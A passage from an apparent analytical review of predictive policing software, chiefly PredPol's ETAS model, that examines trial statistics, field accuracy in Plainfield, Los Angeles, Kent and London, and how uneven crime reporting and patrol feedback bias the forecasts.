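The minutes varied widely from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 400. Officers went to the boxes when they had nothing more urgent to do. In Foothill and Southwest, the daily total also rose over the months.

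### Where the 7.4 per cent comes from

Mohler and colleagues used this variation to estimate the effect of patrols on crime. They fitted a straight line:

$$Y_{ij}=\mu_j+\beta X_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *Y* is the number of target crimes in the whole of division *j* on day *i*, and *X* is the number of minutes officers spent in boxes that day. The constant μⱼ is the expected number of crimes on a day when officers spend no time in boxes (it is unrelated to the background rate in ETAS), ε is random variation, and β is the change in daily crime for each extra minute. They fitted the line separately to the ETAS days, the analyst days and all days together.

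| Days | Change in crimes per 1,000 minutes in boxes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS | −0.98 | 0.43 |
| Analyst | −0.47 | 0.51 |
| All | −0.75 | 0.33 |

At the average patrol time of ten hours a day, the ETAS slope gives about 0.6 fewer crimes a day, or 4.3 a week. That is 7.4 per cent of the 58.2 crimes a week that the regression estimates for the average division with no patrol time in the boxes. The 7.4 per cent therefore compares patrolling the ETAS boxes with not patrolling them, rather than comparing ETAS with the analysts.

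The trial randomised the map for each day, but not the time officers spent on patrol. Mohler and colleagues correctly argue that because the map was random, patrol time was independent of the experimental condition. But the slope measures the effect of patrols only if patrol time was independent of everything else that affects crime, and it plainly was not. On a day with many burglaries and car thefts, officers are busy answering calls and taking reports, and have less time to spend in the boxes. Crime is then high and patrol time low, whether or not patrols deter anybody.

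Even a small effect of this kind could produce the result. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that if each extra target crime, along with whatever other work tends to accompany it, kept officers out of the boxes for about 20 minutes, the regression would give the whole ETAS slope without any deterrence. The upward trend in patrol time is another weakness. If crime in Southwest fell between May and January while officers were getting used to the boxes and spending more time in them, the line would also slope down, and the regression has no term for the season or the day of the week.

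Busy days should distort the two slopes in much the same way, since officers faced the same demands whichever map they had. The difference between the slopes is therefore a fairer test of ETAS than either slope alone. The slopes differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, which is about 0.8 times the standard error of 0.67. If the two kinds of map were equally effective, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than 40 per cent of the time.

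The paper's abstract reports a significant effect for ETAS and no significant effect for the analysts, but the two estimates are statistically indistinguishable, so this contrast does not show that ETAS was better. One estimate can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is not significant.

The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. In Southwest, the ETAS boxes contained 4.7 per cent of crime on days without directed patrols. If officers had prevented all of those crimes, the division's total would have fallen by 4.7 per cent, well short of the estimated 7.4 per cent. The boxes contained 46 crimes over the 117 days without directed patrols and 38 over the 117 days with them, a difference of eight that could easily be chance. That is 0.07 fewer crimes a day, compared with about 0.6 in the regression estimate.

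So if the regression is right, about nine out of ten prevented crimes would have happened outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues do expect benefits to spread, because they think an offender who sees a patrol car decides to lie low and commits no crime anywhere during that time. This may well happen. But if most of the benefit arises elsewhere in the division, it is less clear why the exact choice of 150-metre boxes should double that benefit.

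### Comparing the days themselves

The generator randomly assigned each day to a map, so a much simpler test is to compare the average number of crimes on ETAS days with the average on analyst days. This test needs no patrol minutes. The paper does not report the comparison, but dividing the total crimes in its table of patrolled days by the number of assigned days gives a rough answer.

| Division | Crimes per ETAS day | Crimes per analyst day |
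|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| All three | 7.8 | 7.7 |

The figures are rough because the table omits Southwest shifts in which the analyst drew fewer than 20 boxes, so it misses some crimes on analyst days. The silent test data include 986 crimes on those days, compared with 936 in the table. With the higher count, the analyst figure rises to 8.4 in Southwest and 7.9 overall, which puts ETAS slightly ahead. The Foothill totals also look low beside the regression, which implies more than six crimes a day there. None of these corrections shows a clear gap between the ETAS and analyst figures.

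This is the comparison that matters to a police chief who already has an analyst. Jerry Ratcliffe made a similar point at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). He said "The comparison point is not no policing" and argued for judging prediction against what police do now.

The absence of a gap is weak evidence against ETAS, however, because the trial was too small to detect one reliably. The number of target crimes in a division varies by about three from day to day, so even with 510 days, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.27 crimes a day. If the regression slopes are accurate, the gap should be about a third of a crime a day, and the trial had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a gap that size. An 80% chance, the conventional standard, would have required about 2,500 days.

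That calculation uses the regression's generous estimate. A more cautious one uses the silent tests in Southwest, where about 0.39 crimes a day fell in the ETAS boxes and 0.17 in the analyst's. If patrols prevented half the crimes in any box they visited and none elsewhere, ETAS would prevent about 0.11 more crimes a day than the analyst. Detecting a difference that small would take about 60 years in one division like Southwest, or three years in all 21 Los Angeles divisions at once.

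Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) ran into the same obstacle in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*. They tested patrols in boxes chosen by HunchLab, a rival product, and counted crime inside the boxes instead of across a division. Patrols by marked cars were associated with a 31 per cent fall in property crime, but the counts were so low that the trial lacked statistical power. At the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe put the reduction at three crimes over three months in three patrolled boxes.

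Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, then examined four alternative designs for such a trial. Only the design with larger patrol areas had acceptable statistical power. Researchers who count crime inside small boxes have too few events to detect an effect. Counting across a whole division gives them plenty of events, but the daily variation in crime hides the effect.

The raw comparison might also understate the effect of ETAS. If patrols on an ETAS day still deterred burglars the next day, a following analyst day would also have less crime, and the two averages would be closer together. Mohler and colleagues treated the days as independent, citing evidence that the effect of a patrol lasts about two hours, and they proposed buffer days or randomising whole weeks in future trials. Officers may also have kept watching boxes that stayed in the same place for weeks, out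 of habit, on days when they were assigned another map.

### The case for the trials

Most tests of crime forecasting use historical records. Mohler and colleagues ran theirs with live data, analysts who had their own methods and intelligence, and officers who also had calls to answer. They argue that without such a test, practitioners would never accept that an algorithm could match a human expert. The software ran unattended and forecast crime more accurately than trained analysts in two countries with different styles of policing.

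Mohler and colleagues also had good reasons for their design. Many hotspot policing experiments had used far more officers than a police force can normally spare. In an earlier trial in Philadelphia, new recruits walked hotspots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23 per cent lower than in comparison areas. Mohler and colleagues tested what a division could achieve with about ten hours a day of the time its officers already had between calls. Counting crime across the whole division guards against mistaking displacement within it for prevention, and random assignment guards against a poor match between treated and untreated places.

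Finally, they point out that the results are consistent with each other. The ETAS slope is 2.1 times the analysts' slope, and ETAS was 1.4 to 2.2 times as accurate in the silent tests. If patrols prevent a fixed share of the crime in the boxes they visit, patrols sent to better-chosen boxes should prevent proportionately more. The argument is sensible, and the estimates agree with it in direction. Their agreement in size is weak evidence, because the analysts' slope is so uncertain that the ratio could have taken almost any value.

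The projected savings depend on the same slopes. The researchers multiplied the prevented crimes by published estimates of what each crime costs victims, police, courts and offenders. They estimated savings of $17.3 million a year if the whole city used ETAS and $8.2 million if patrols followed the analysts' maps. Both figures are relative to no patrol in the boxes, and neither deducts the cost of the officers' time. The additional $9.1 million from using ETAS instead of the maps depends entirely on the difference between two slopes that were not statistically distinguishable.

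### Who ran the trials, and how others rated them

Five of the paper's authors had a stake in PredPol, and two others worked for the police forces that hosted the trials. The financial interest matters most where the researchers could choose the analysis, as when they presented a regression on patrol minutes instead of the plain comparison between randomised days. It matters less for the accuracy figures, which anyone with the boxes and the crime records can check.

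CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's rating site, grades the programme "Promising" on the basis of the trial, which is more favourable than the results warrant. The site's summary describes the 7.4 per cent as a statistically significant reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' predictions. The paper contains no such result, because it tests whether each slope differs from zero but not whether the two slopes differ from each other.

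The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, an entry in a database that classifies policing studies, rates the trial "Very Rigorous; Effective". The entry accurately reports that patrol time had a significant effect on ETAS days but not on analyst days. However, the trial is rigorous because the map was chosen at random, and the finding of effectiveness comes from patrol time, which was not randomly assigned.

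A National Academies committee that reviewed the field as a whole was more guarded. Three years after the trial was published, it wrote, in a passage that Taylor and Ratcliffe quote, that there were "insufficient rigorous empirical studies" to draw firm conclusions about crime prediction software. The committee also found it hard to distinguish predictive policing from ordinary hotspot policing, and the two are similar when the predicted boxes stay in the same place from day to day.

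*What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a 2026 commentary from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, calls the trial the most favourable finding on PredPol but says the authors' financial stake tempers it. It contrasts the result with an independent randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which tested a different model built by the police department and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

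*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review by Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues, found that only six of 161 studies had tested forecasts in the field. The Los Angeles trial is not among the six because the review covered only systems that combine several sources of data, and ETAS needs only police crime records.

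## Accuracy and use after PredPol was sold to police forces

PredPol's founders helped run the Los Angeles and Kent trials and analysed the results. Police forces that later bought the software mostly used it without researchers involved, and few kept records good enough to test it. The most detailed outside check of its accuracy used forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, which received 80 a day. The check worked only because Plainfield's officers ignored the forecasts.

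### Plainfield's unused forecasts

A correct forecast can look wrong if it brings a patrol, because the officers may deter the crime. To score forecasts fairly, The Markup needed to know which boxes officers had visited. It asked all 38 police forces in its sample for records of these visits, called dosage records, but only Plainfield supplied more than a day or two of data.

Those records show officers inside an active box for 129 of the 23,760 forecasts issued between 25 February and 18 December 2018, or one in 184. The rate was so low that the reporters first thought the file was incomplete. Plainfield officials then told them that the department had never used the software to direct patrols, and that the 129 visits were by officers who happened to be passing. The city had therefore unintentionally tested the forecasts without acting on them.

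The Markup dropped the forecasts for boxes that police had visited, which left 23,631. It counted a forecast as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the shift. The company's boxes were slightly smaller than the advertised 500 feet and often off-centre. The reporters therefore drew boxes of 600 by 600 feet, which cover 44 per cent more ground than a 500-foot box and so favour the software. They also located hundreds of crimes by hand, because Google's geocoding service sometimes put an address hundreds or thousands of feet from its true position. PredPol used the same service, at least in its early years, so some past crimes may have entered its model in the wrong place.

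| Type of crime | Forecasts | Crimes reported | Crimes matched | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 14% | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 7% | 0.1% |
| Vehicle theft and gun crime | about 7,800 | 81 | 6 | 7% | – |
| All | 23,631 | 336 | 34 | 10% | under 0.5% |

The 20 robberies and assaults matched 32 forecasts because some boxes overlapped in place and time. Adding the visited forecasts back in made no significant difference. None of the 81 visited boxes for robbery, assault or burglary had a matching crime, which is unsurprising at these rates.

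### How good is 0.6 per cent?

In Plainfield, the software issued 5,722 forecasts for robbery and assault, about 19 a day, while police recorded 139 such crimes, about one every two days. If each crime matched only one forecast, at most 2.4 per cent of the forecasts could have been correct. The equivalent maximum for burglary was 1.1 per cent. Overlapping shifts raise these limits somewhat, since two forecasts can match the same crime.

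The low precision still matters to a patrol commander because officers spending 20 minutes in each robbery and assault box would have spent about 60 hours for every box in which a predicted crime occurred, and they might not have been there when it happened. For burglary, the figure would have been more than 300 hours. A shorter list of boxes would probably have raised the precision but missed more crimes.

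Precision depends heavily on the number of boxes, so it cannot show on its own whether the model had any skill, but a comparison with randomly placed boxes can. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and each forecast lasted one shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes, so the average number of active boxes gives the share of the city the software flagged at any moment.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
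|---|---|---|
| Boxes active at any moment | 9 | 16 |
| Share of the city they cover | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Crimes that random boxes would catch | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Crimes that the forecasts caught | 20 | 8 |
| Forecasts compared with random boxes | 7 times better | 2 times better |

For robbery and assault, the advantage rises to 12 times if each matching box counts separately, giving 32 matches against 2.7. The higher figure allows for overlapping boxes covering less ground than separate ones. For burglary, a precision of 0.1 per cent means roughly ten matching forecasts, or two to three times the random score. But random boxes would match eight or more burglaries about one time in 20, so the evidence of skill at predicting burglary is weak.

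The Markup concluded that the software predicted crime at a rate "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That is fair for burglary, but the forecasts for robbery and assault were far better than chance.

Choosing boxes at random is a very weak baseline. Much of any city consists of back gardens, railway land and quiet residential streets where almost nobody reports a robbery, and a forecaster gains a large advantage just by avoiding them. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all recorded crime happened on 4.5 per cent of blocks, a ratio of 11. A real forecast could not be expected to reach that ratio, because it comes from 14 years of crime ranked after the event, but a list of known trouble spots might still achieve a score of 7 to 12. The Markup points out that any officer who polices a community would notice where crime keeps happening.

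A map of the previous year's robberies would be a fairer comparison for PredPol's forecasts. The Markup published its code and data, including the forecasts and the dosage records, but the crime reports it obtained cover less than a year, so building that map would require older reports from the Plainfield police.

The Markup also counted a crime of any kind, from fraud to drug possession, as a match and got a figure of 18 per cent. It describes this as the share of forecasts that matched a crime, but that would mean about 4,250 matching forecasts in a period with only 3,066 crime reports. The figure is more plausibly the share of crimes that matched a forecast, in which case randomly placed boxes would have matched about 8 per cent.

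Some of the misses may be errors in the crime records. Less than half of violent crime victims in the United States report to the police, so a forecast could count as a miss even though an unreported robbery happened in the flagged box. The time of a burglary is also often uncertain. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) found that in two English towns, Reading and Slough, the possible time of the offence fell within a single eight-hour shift for 91 per cent of robberies but only 45 per cent of home burglaries. A Plainfield burglary in the right box could therefore count as a miss because the police recorded the wrong half of the day, which may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of crime.

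The Plainfield result is closer to the founders' trials than the headline figures suggest. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, about one ETAS box in 100 had a target crime during its shift. Plainfield received twice as many forecasts a day as Southwest but had about a seventh as many target crimes, so a smaller share of its forecasts was bound to be correct. When police in Elgin, Illinois, a city about twice the size of Plainfield, complained about the forecasts, the company warned them that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime", according to a thesis that The Markup quotes.

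### How Los Angeles used the boxes

Los Angeles had far more crime than Plainfield and far more interest in the software. By 2019 all its police divisions could use PredPol, but only for car theft and theft from vehicles. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of how officers used the boxes. It used satellite tracking of patrol cars in January 2019. Officers made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes that month, and most were very short.

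| Length of visit | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
| More than 1 hour | 195 | 1% |

Most of these visits were probably cars passing through on their way somewhere else. A third of the boxes had three visits or fewer in the month. The busiest box had 458 visits because it contained a police building, and the second busiest also contained one. Five visits supposedly lasted more than ten hours, but according to their logs, the officers were elsewhere answering calls.

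Los Angeles officers spent 1,293 hours at forecast locations in January 2019, or about two hours a day for each of the city's 21 divisions. In the founders' trials, officers had logged about ten hours a day per division, and a typical stop had lasted 20 minutes. Los Angeles received roughly 1,000 forecasts a day, so each one got an average of about two and a half minutes of police time. PredPol had suggested as much as 15 minutes every two hours. Any effect the forecasts had on crime in Los Angeles by then must have come from much lighter patrols than the trials had tested.

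The inspector general's office also tried to find out whether crime fell as patrol time rose. The department's main tracking system recorded 41 per cent more hours in the boxes in 2018 than in 2017, while vehicle crime fell by 3 per cent. But officers had to enter a code by hand each time they arrived at or left a box, and the recorded hours did not match the satellite data. For the Devonshire division, the department's system showed 3,877 hours in the year and PredPol's showed 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. The office said it could not tell whether the software had reduced crime. Even with accurate hours, a 3 per cent citywide fall would have proved little, because no part of the city went without the software for comparison.

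The office recommended independent evaluations. In October 2019 the department announced changes to the programme (Los Angeles Times, *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data*, 2019). It dropped PredPol the following April to save money, and its memo, quoted by BuzzFeed News, mentioned a freeze on new contracts. Police chief Michel Moore spoke of projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars (The Next Web, *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias*, 2020). The department had been getting the software free in 2019, so these costs suggest that it faced a new bill, and no evaluation had given it a strong reason to pay.

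### Kent and London

Kent Police adopted PredPol's software across the county in April 2013, after the model had beaten a police analyst in the force's own silent test. Street violence had fallen by 6 per cent during a four-month trial in the north of the county. The system cost £100,000 a year. According to KentOnline, a local news site, the force supplied five years of recorded crime and three years of reports of anti-social behaviour, whereas the model used only one year of crime data in the founders' trials.

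Crime rose in the first year. The police blamed officers who did not know how to use the software, according to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*. Officers do seem to have spent time in the boxes later. From August 2014 to January 2015, Bryant and colleagues calculate, the average box received 30 minutes of patrol out of a possible 12 hours. The standard deviation was 42 minutes, larger than the average itself, so a minority of boxes must have received most of the attention. (They do not name Kent's supplier, but Kent was using PredPol at the time.)

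Kent ended the contract in March 2018 after reviewing its cost and effectiveness. The BBC reported that Superintendent John Phillips credited the software with a "good record" of forecasting where crime would happen, but found it harder to show that the force had used the forecasts to reduce crime. The founders' data also support the accuracy claim far better than the crime reduction claim. Chris Carter, chairman of the county's police federation, told the BBC that he had found the software really useful as a neighbourhood inspector, but that officers had less time for it as crime rose and resources shrank.

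London's Metropolitan Police compared several forecasting systems before committing to one. By late 2014 it was using three commercial products in two boroughs each, and a map designed by its own analysts in most of the others. That map gave a crime from the past week three times the weight of one from two to three weeks earlier, and gave more weight to nearby crimes. It was a prospective hotspot map whose weights fell in steps rather than smoothly.

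Bryant and colleagues tested the accuracy of all four systems by having them forecast crime in Reading and Slough from January to April 2015. Each system could flag about 0.3 square kilometres per town for each type of crime and each eight-hour shift. The evaluation kept the products anonymous, so its results cannot be attributed to PredPol.

| Town | Hit rate, lowest to highest system | PAI, lowest to highest system |
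|---|---|---|
| Reading | 8.7–17.7% | 11.3–23.0 |
| Slough | 4.0–10.1% | 4.8–10.5 |

In Reading, only the gap between the best and worst systems was statistically significant, and the ranking differed between the towns. The test covered 293 crimes in Reading and 455 in Slough, too few to show that the systems were equally good, but it showed that the Metropolitan Police had little reason to expect a large gain from paying for one.

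Hit rates depended more on the type of crime than on the forecasting system. In Reading they ranged from 0 to 5 per cent for burglary and from 13 to 54 per cent for theft from the person, which includes pickpocketing. Most of the successful theft forecasts were for the town's main shopping district, where pickpocketing could be expected without an ETAS model.

### What officers made of the forecasts

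Officers in different forces made similar complaints. In the London surveys that Bryant and colleagues summarise, between a third and two thirds of officers were sceptical, most often because the boxes fell in places they already considered risky. Officers said they came across little crime when the boxes fell elsewhere. In an online survey of about 100 people, 56 per cent judged the forecasts inaccurate or no better than earlier methods, and only 23 per cent used the maps on every shift. Respondents volunteered, so the survey may over-represent people with strong opinions.

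Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, described the same reaction in her 2019 master's thesis. Officers "routinely question the prediction method", she wrote, and many thought their own training and experience led them to similar predictions. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, also concluded that they learned little from the software that they did not already know, according to the R Street Institute. Elgin's police used the software from February 2018 to July 2020, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Elgin Police Department*.

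These complaints are poor evidence that the forecasts were inaccurate. A good forecast of a stable hotspot should agree with what experienced officers know, and officers will nearly always find nothing even in a high-risk box, because precision is around 1 per cent at best. The complaints are better evidence of how useful the software was. Software that mostly confirms what officers know can help a new recruit or an understaffed analyst, but it will seldom change where an experienced officer goes.

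Success stories are weak evidence of PredPol's accuracy. The company's website quoted Larry Brown, a Plainfield police sergeant, on a restaurant robbery ten feet from a prediction. Captain David Guarino of the same department told The Markup that he did not know of the incident and did not believe officers had used the software often, "if at all". A match like the one Brown described is unsurprising, since 32 robbery and assault predictions came true in ten months, while for each of them hundreds of prediction boxes had no matching crime.

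In one account from Kent, officers who drove to a forecast box outside the usual hotspots found a mother and child who had both been sexually assaulted, and police arrested a suspect nearby. But Kent later listed the crimes used as inputs to the software as burglary, criminal damage, anti-social behaviour and theft, so the forecast was probably for a different type of crime.

Before-and-after figures from police forces are slightly stronger evidence than anecdotes. Atlanta tried PredPol in two of its police zones in 2013, and crime there fell by 8 and 9 per cent while it rose in the zones without the software. The city then extended it to every zone, which ended the comparison. Because the trial covered only two zones, which were not chosen at random, a local change unrelated to the software could have produced the same result. The Markup looked for a more direct effect by asking the other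 37 forces in its sample for any arrest that had resulted from a forecast, and none could name one. The lack of arrests is weak evidence that the software failed, because its stated purpose was to deter crime by having officers visible.

### Randomised trials of other forecasts

The randomised trials run by researchers without a stake in PredPol tested the wider idea of sending patrols to forecast locations, using other models and tactics, and none tested PredPol's software. The R Street Institute's July 2026 review of the field found that more rigorous tests showed more modest results.

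The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own statistical model to forecast property crime. In 2012, three of six districts received maps of high-risk squares, and the other three policed their hotspots as usual. Researchers from RAND, a US research institute, found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups. The trial could have missed a moderate effect because each group had only three districts and commanders used the maps unevenly.

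In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues used HunchLab, a rival to PredPol, and randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions. In some districts, officers only learned where the predicted boxes were. In others, a marked or an unmarked car was assigned to patrol the boxes, and the remaining districts carried on as usual. Officers in the unmarked cars often wore plain clothes, and neither kind of car took ordinary emergency calls. Marked cars were associated with a 31 per cent fall in property crime, but the fall was not statistically significant. The other two tactics showed no meaningful reduction.

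CrimeSolutions rates the Philadelphia programme "No Effects" and the founders' trial "Promising". But the Philadelphia result is uncertain, because it is equally consistent with marked cars having a useful effect and having no effect.

The clearest reduction in crime came in a year-long crossover trial in Pittsburgh by Fitzpatrick and colleagues. Parts of the city switched between receiving extra patrols in the forecast hotspots and serving as the comparison. The patrolled hotspots covered about 0.5 per cent of the city, and serious violent crime in them was about 25 per cent lower. Foot patrols produced a statistically significant reduction, while car patrols did not. The percentage fall was larger in temporary hotspots than in chronic ones, but patrols in chronic hotspots prevented more crimes in total because more crime happens there.

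The Pittsburgh trial compared patrolled and unpatrolled hotspots chosen by the same models, so it measured the effect of the patrols, not how much better the models were than a simple count of past crimes. Driving through PredPol's boxes for a few seconds at a time also differs greatly from the patrols that worked in Pittsburgh.

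## Reported crime, police patrols and who gets targeted

Crime forecasting models learn from police records, which leave out crimes that nobody reported and include offences recorded only because an officer was there to see them. If both happened at the same rate everywhere, the ranking of boxes would hardly change, but both rates vary from place to place.

### How a crime gets into the records

Victims decide whether most burglaries and assaults reach the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites US survey figures for 2018 in which victims or others reported 63 per cent of robberies, 38 per cent of simple assaults and 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. Older victims and women are more likely to report, and so are people whose attacker injured them or had a weapon. In one study the paper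 cites, assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate, 44 per cent, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other combinations of offender and victim race.

How often people report crime also depends on the police. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on predictive algorithms, describes a study of 26 large US cities in which having 10 per cent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.5 per cent higher reporting rate for household thefts. Another study estimated that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

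When no victim reports an offence, police records mostly show where officers looked. New York police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after a change of strategy moved enforcement from the subway and lower Manhattan to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests by housing officers rose from none to 3,769, while arrests by transit officers fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. A hotspot map of those arrests would have shown the offence multiplying and moving across the city, although much of the change was in policing.

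A simple formula separates crime from its record. If *q*ₙ(*t*) is the share of crimes in box *n* that reach the database, the intensity of recorded crime is

$$\lambda_n^{\text{rec}}(t)=q_n(t)\,\lambda_n(t)$$

The published ETAS formula has no term for reporting or for police presence. Fitting it to police data therefore estimates the rate of recorded crime, and the forecast uses that rate as if it were the rate of all crime. A box with ten burglaries a year, half of them reported, ranks below a box with six, all reported. The places and dates in police records are not enough to correct this, because a low crime rate with full reporting can produce the same records as a higher one with less reporting. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as a victim survey or a log of patrols.

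The model gives an offence discovered by a patrol the same weight as one reported by a resident. With the values in the earlier two-box example, either kind adds 0.02 crimes a day to the box's intensity and stays in the record for a year. Researchers have proposed corrections that filter the records before the fit, account for missing reports in the fit, or restrict the forecasts. None of the corrections described below includes patrols as a term in the intensity.

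### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac measured drug crime in Oakland, California, without using police data. They built a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents who match the city's demographics, and combined it with a national health survey to estimate the number of illegal drug users in each 150-metre square. The survey showed similar drug use across racial groups, so the estimated users were distributed roughly as the population was.

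Police records for 2010, by contrast, showed drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas whose residents are largely non-white and poor. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records, made a forecast for every day of 2011, and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Any method that ranks squares by past records would have produced similar results. The difference between those records and the survey is the informative part of the result.

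A second run of the simulation included the assumption that officers find more crime where they go. Each time the algorithm flagged a square, the simulation raised the number of crimes observed there by 20 per cent and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than in the first run.

This kind of feedback stops growing, however, once a flagged square's entire one-year record includes the extra 20 per cent, which leaves the square's forecast about a fifth too high. The simulation is better evidence that feedback keeps patrols where they already are than that it grows without limit.

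Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of users' homes is the wrong standard. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where both researchers worked, Lum replied that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. The reply is only partly convincing, because patrol officers find possession mainly in public places, where offences are probably more concentrated than users' homes are. The feedback experiment does not depend on the map of users.

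PredPol's objection was that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, an article on the news site Mic, that drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". He thus conceded the main point about drug data, but not about burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves.

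Lum answered that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because an independent survey existed to check it against, and that reports from residents are uneven too. Isaac added that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the company's predictions in emails to San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013. The Markup (2021) later found nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey, in the leaked data, confirming that the software had been used to predict drug crime. MacDonald responded that PredPol advised police forces against such uses but that each force made its own decisions.

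### When feedback runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the feedback between patrols and recorded crime with an urn model from probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in neighbourhood B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their one patrol to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The neighbourhood without a patrol cannot gain a ball that day, however much crime it has.

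Suppose first that the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but past patrols have left 12 red balls and 8 black ones. A then gets 60 per cent of patrols on average, and this average never changes, because each neighbourhood gains balls in proportion to those it already has. The share in any single run can vary widely. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, A's long-run share has a 95 per cent chance of falling between 29 and 71 per cent.

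Suppose that a patrol has a 55 per cent chance of discovering a crime in A and a 45 per cent chance in B. A fair split would give A 55 per cent of the patrols. At that split, the urn gains on average 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 red balls a day and 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 black ones, so 60 per cent of the new balls are red. Once these raise A's share to 60 per cent, 65 per cent of new balls are red. The proportion of red is always higher among the new balls than in the urn, so A's share rises until it gets virtually every patrol, even though the chance of discovering a crime there is only ten percentage points higher than in B.

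If chance is ignored, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour needs nearly eight years for A's share to reach 70 per cent. Software that always flags the places with the highest scores would reach that share much faster. If A started with one extra ball and the police always patrolled the neighbourhood with more balls, B would never get a patrol, even if it had more crime.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose residents also report 0.55 crimes a day in A and 0.45 in B. Each area's long-run share of patrols then depends on how much weight the forecast gives to crimes that patrols discover.

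| What the police add to the urn | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| Reports only | 55% |
| Reports and discoveries, weighted equally | 57% |
| Reports and discoveries, with discoveries weighted nine times as much | 73% |
| Discoveries only | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that residents' reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. A model of burglary alone is close to the first row, and a model of drug offences is close to the last. The first row is fair only if residents of both neighbourhoods are equally likely to report crime.

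Their correction discards some of the discoveries, and discards more of them in neighbourhoods the police were more likely to visit. With two neighbourhoods, the chance of keeping a discovery equals the other neighbourhood's share of the urn. If A has 70 per cent of the balls, the police keep 30 per cent of discoveries in A and 70 per cent of those in B. The average daily gains are then 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.1155 red balls and 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.0945 black ones. This is a ratio of exactly 55 to 45, so the urn settles at the true ratio.

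The correction changes only the input data, so a police force could apply it to software whose code is secret. But the force has to know each place's chance of getting a patrol, and that chance must never be zero. If a system sends officers only to the top 20 boxes, they discover no offences elsewhere, and reweighting cannot recover the ones they had no chance to see. The force would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places, giving up some accuracy now for better data later.

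The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Its patrols only find crime, whereas patrols that prevented burglaries would lower the count in the boxes they visited and eventually move those boxes off the list.

### Uneven reporting in Bogotá

PredPol's defence relied on victims' reports being a sound basis for forecasts. Akpinar and colleagues tested a system that uses only such reports, so patrols could not affect the data. They took reporting rates from a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, where the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across 19 districts.

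They simulated six years of crime with a self-exciting model, matched it to each district's population and victimisation rate, and deleted crimes at random according to the local reporting rate. They then fitted the same kind of model to about four years of the remaining crimes. For each of the next 189 days, they flagged the 50 one-kilometre-wide cells with the highest forecasts and compared them with the 50 that truly had the highest expected crime. They repeated the whole process 50 times.

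| District | Victims who report | Cells flagged, relative to the correct number | Lowest true crime rate of a flagged cell, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | too few | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 126% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | too many | 0.32 |

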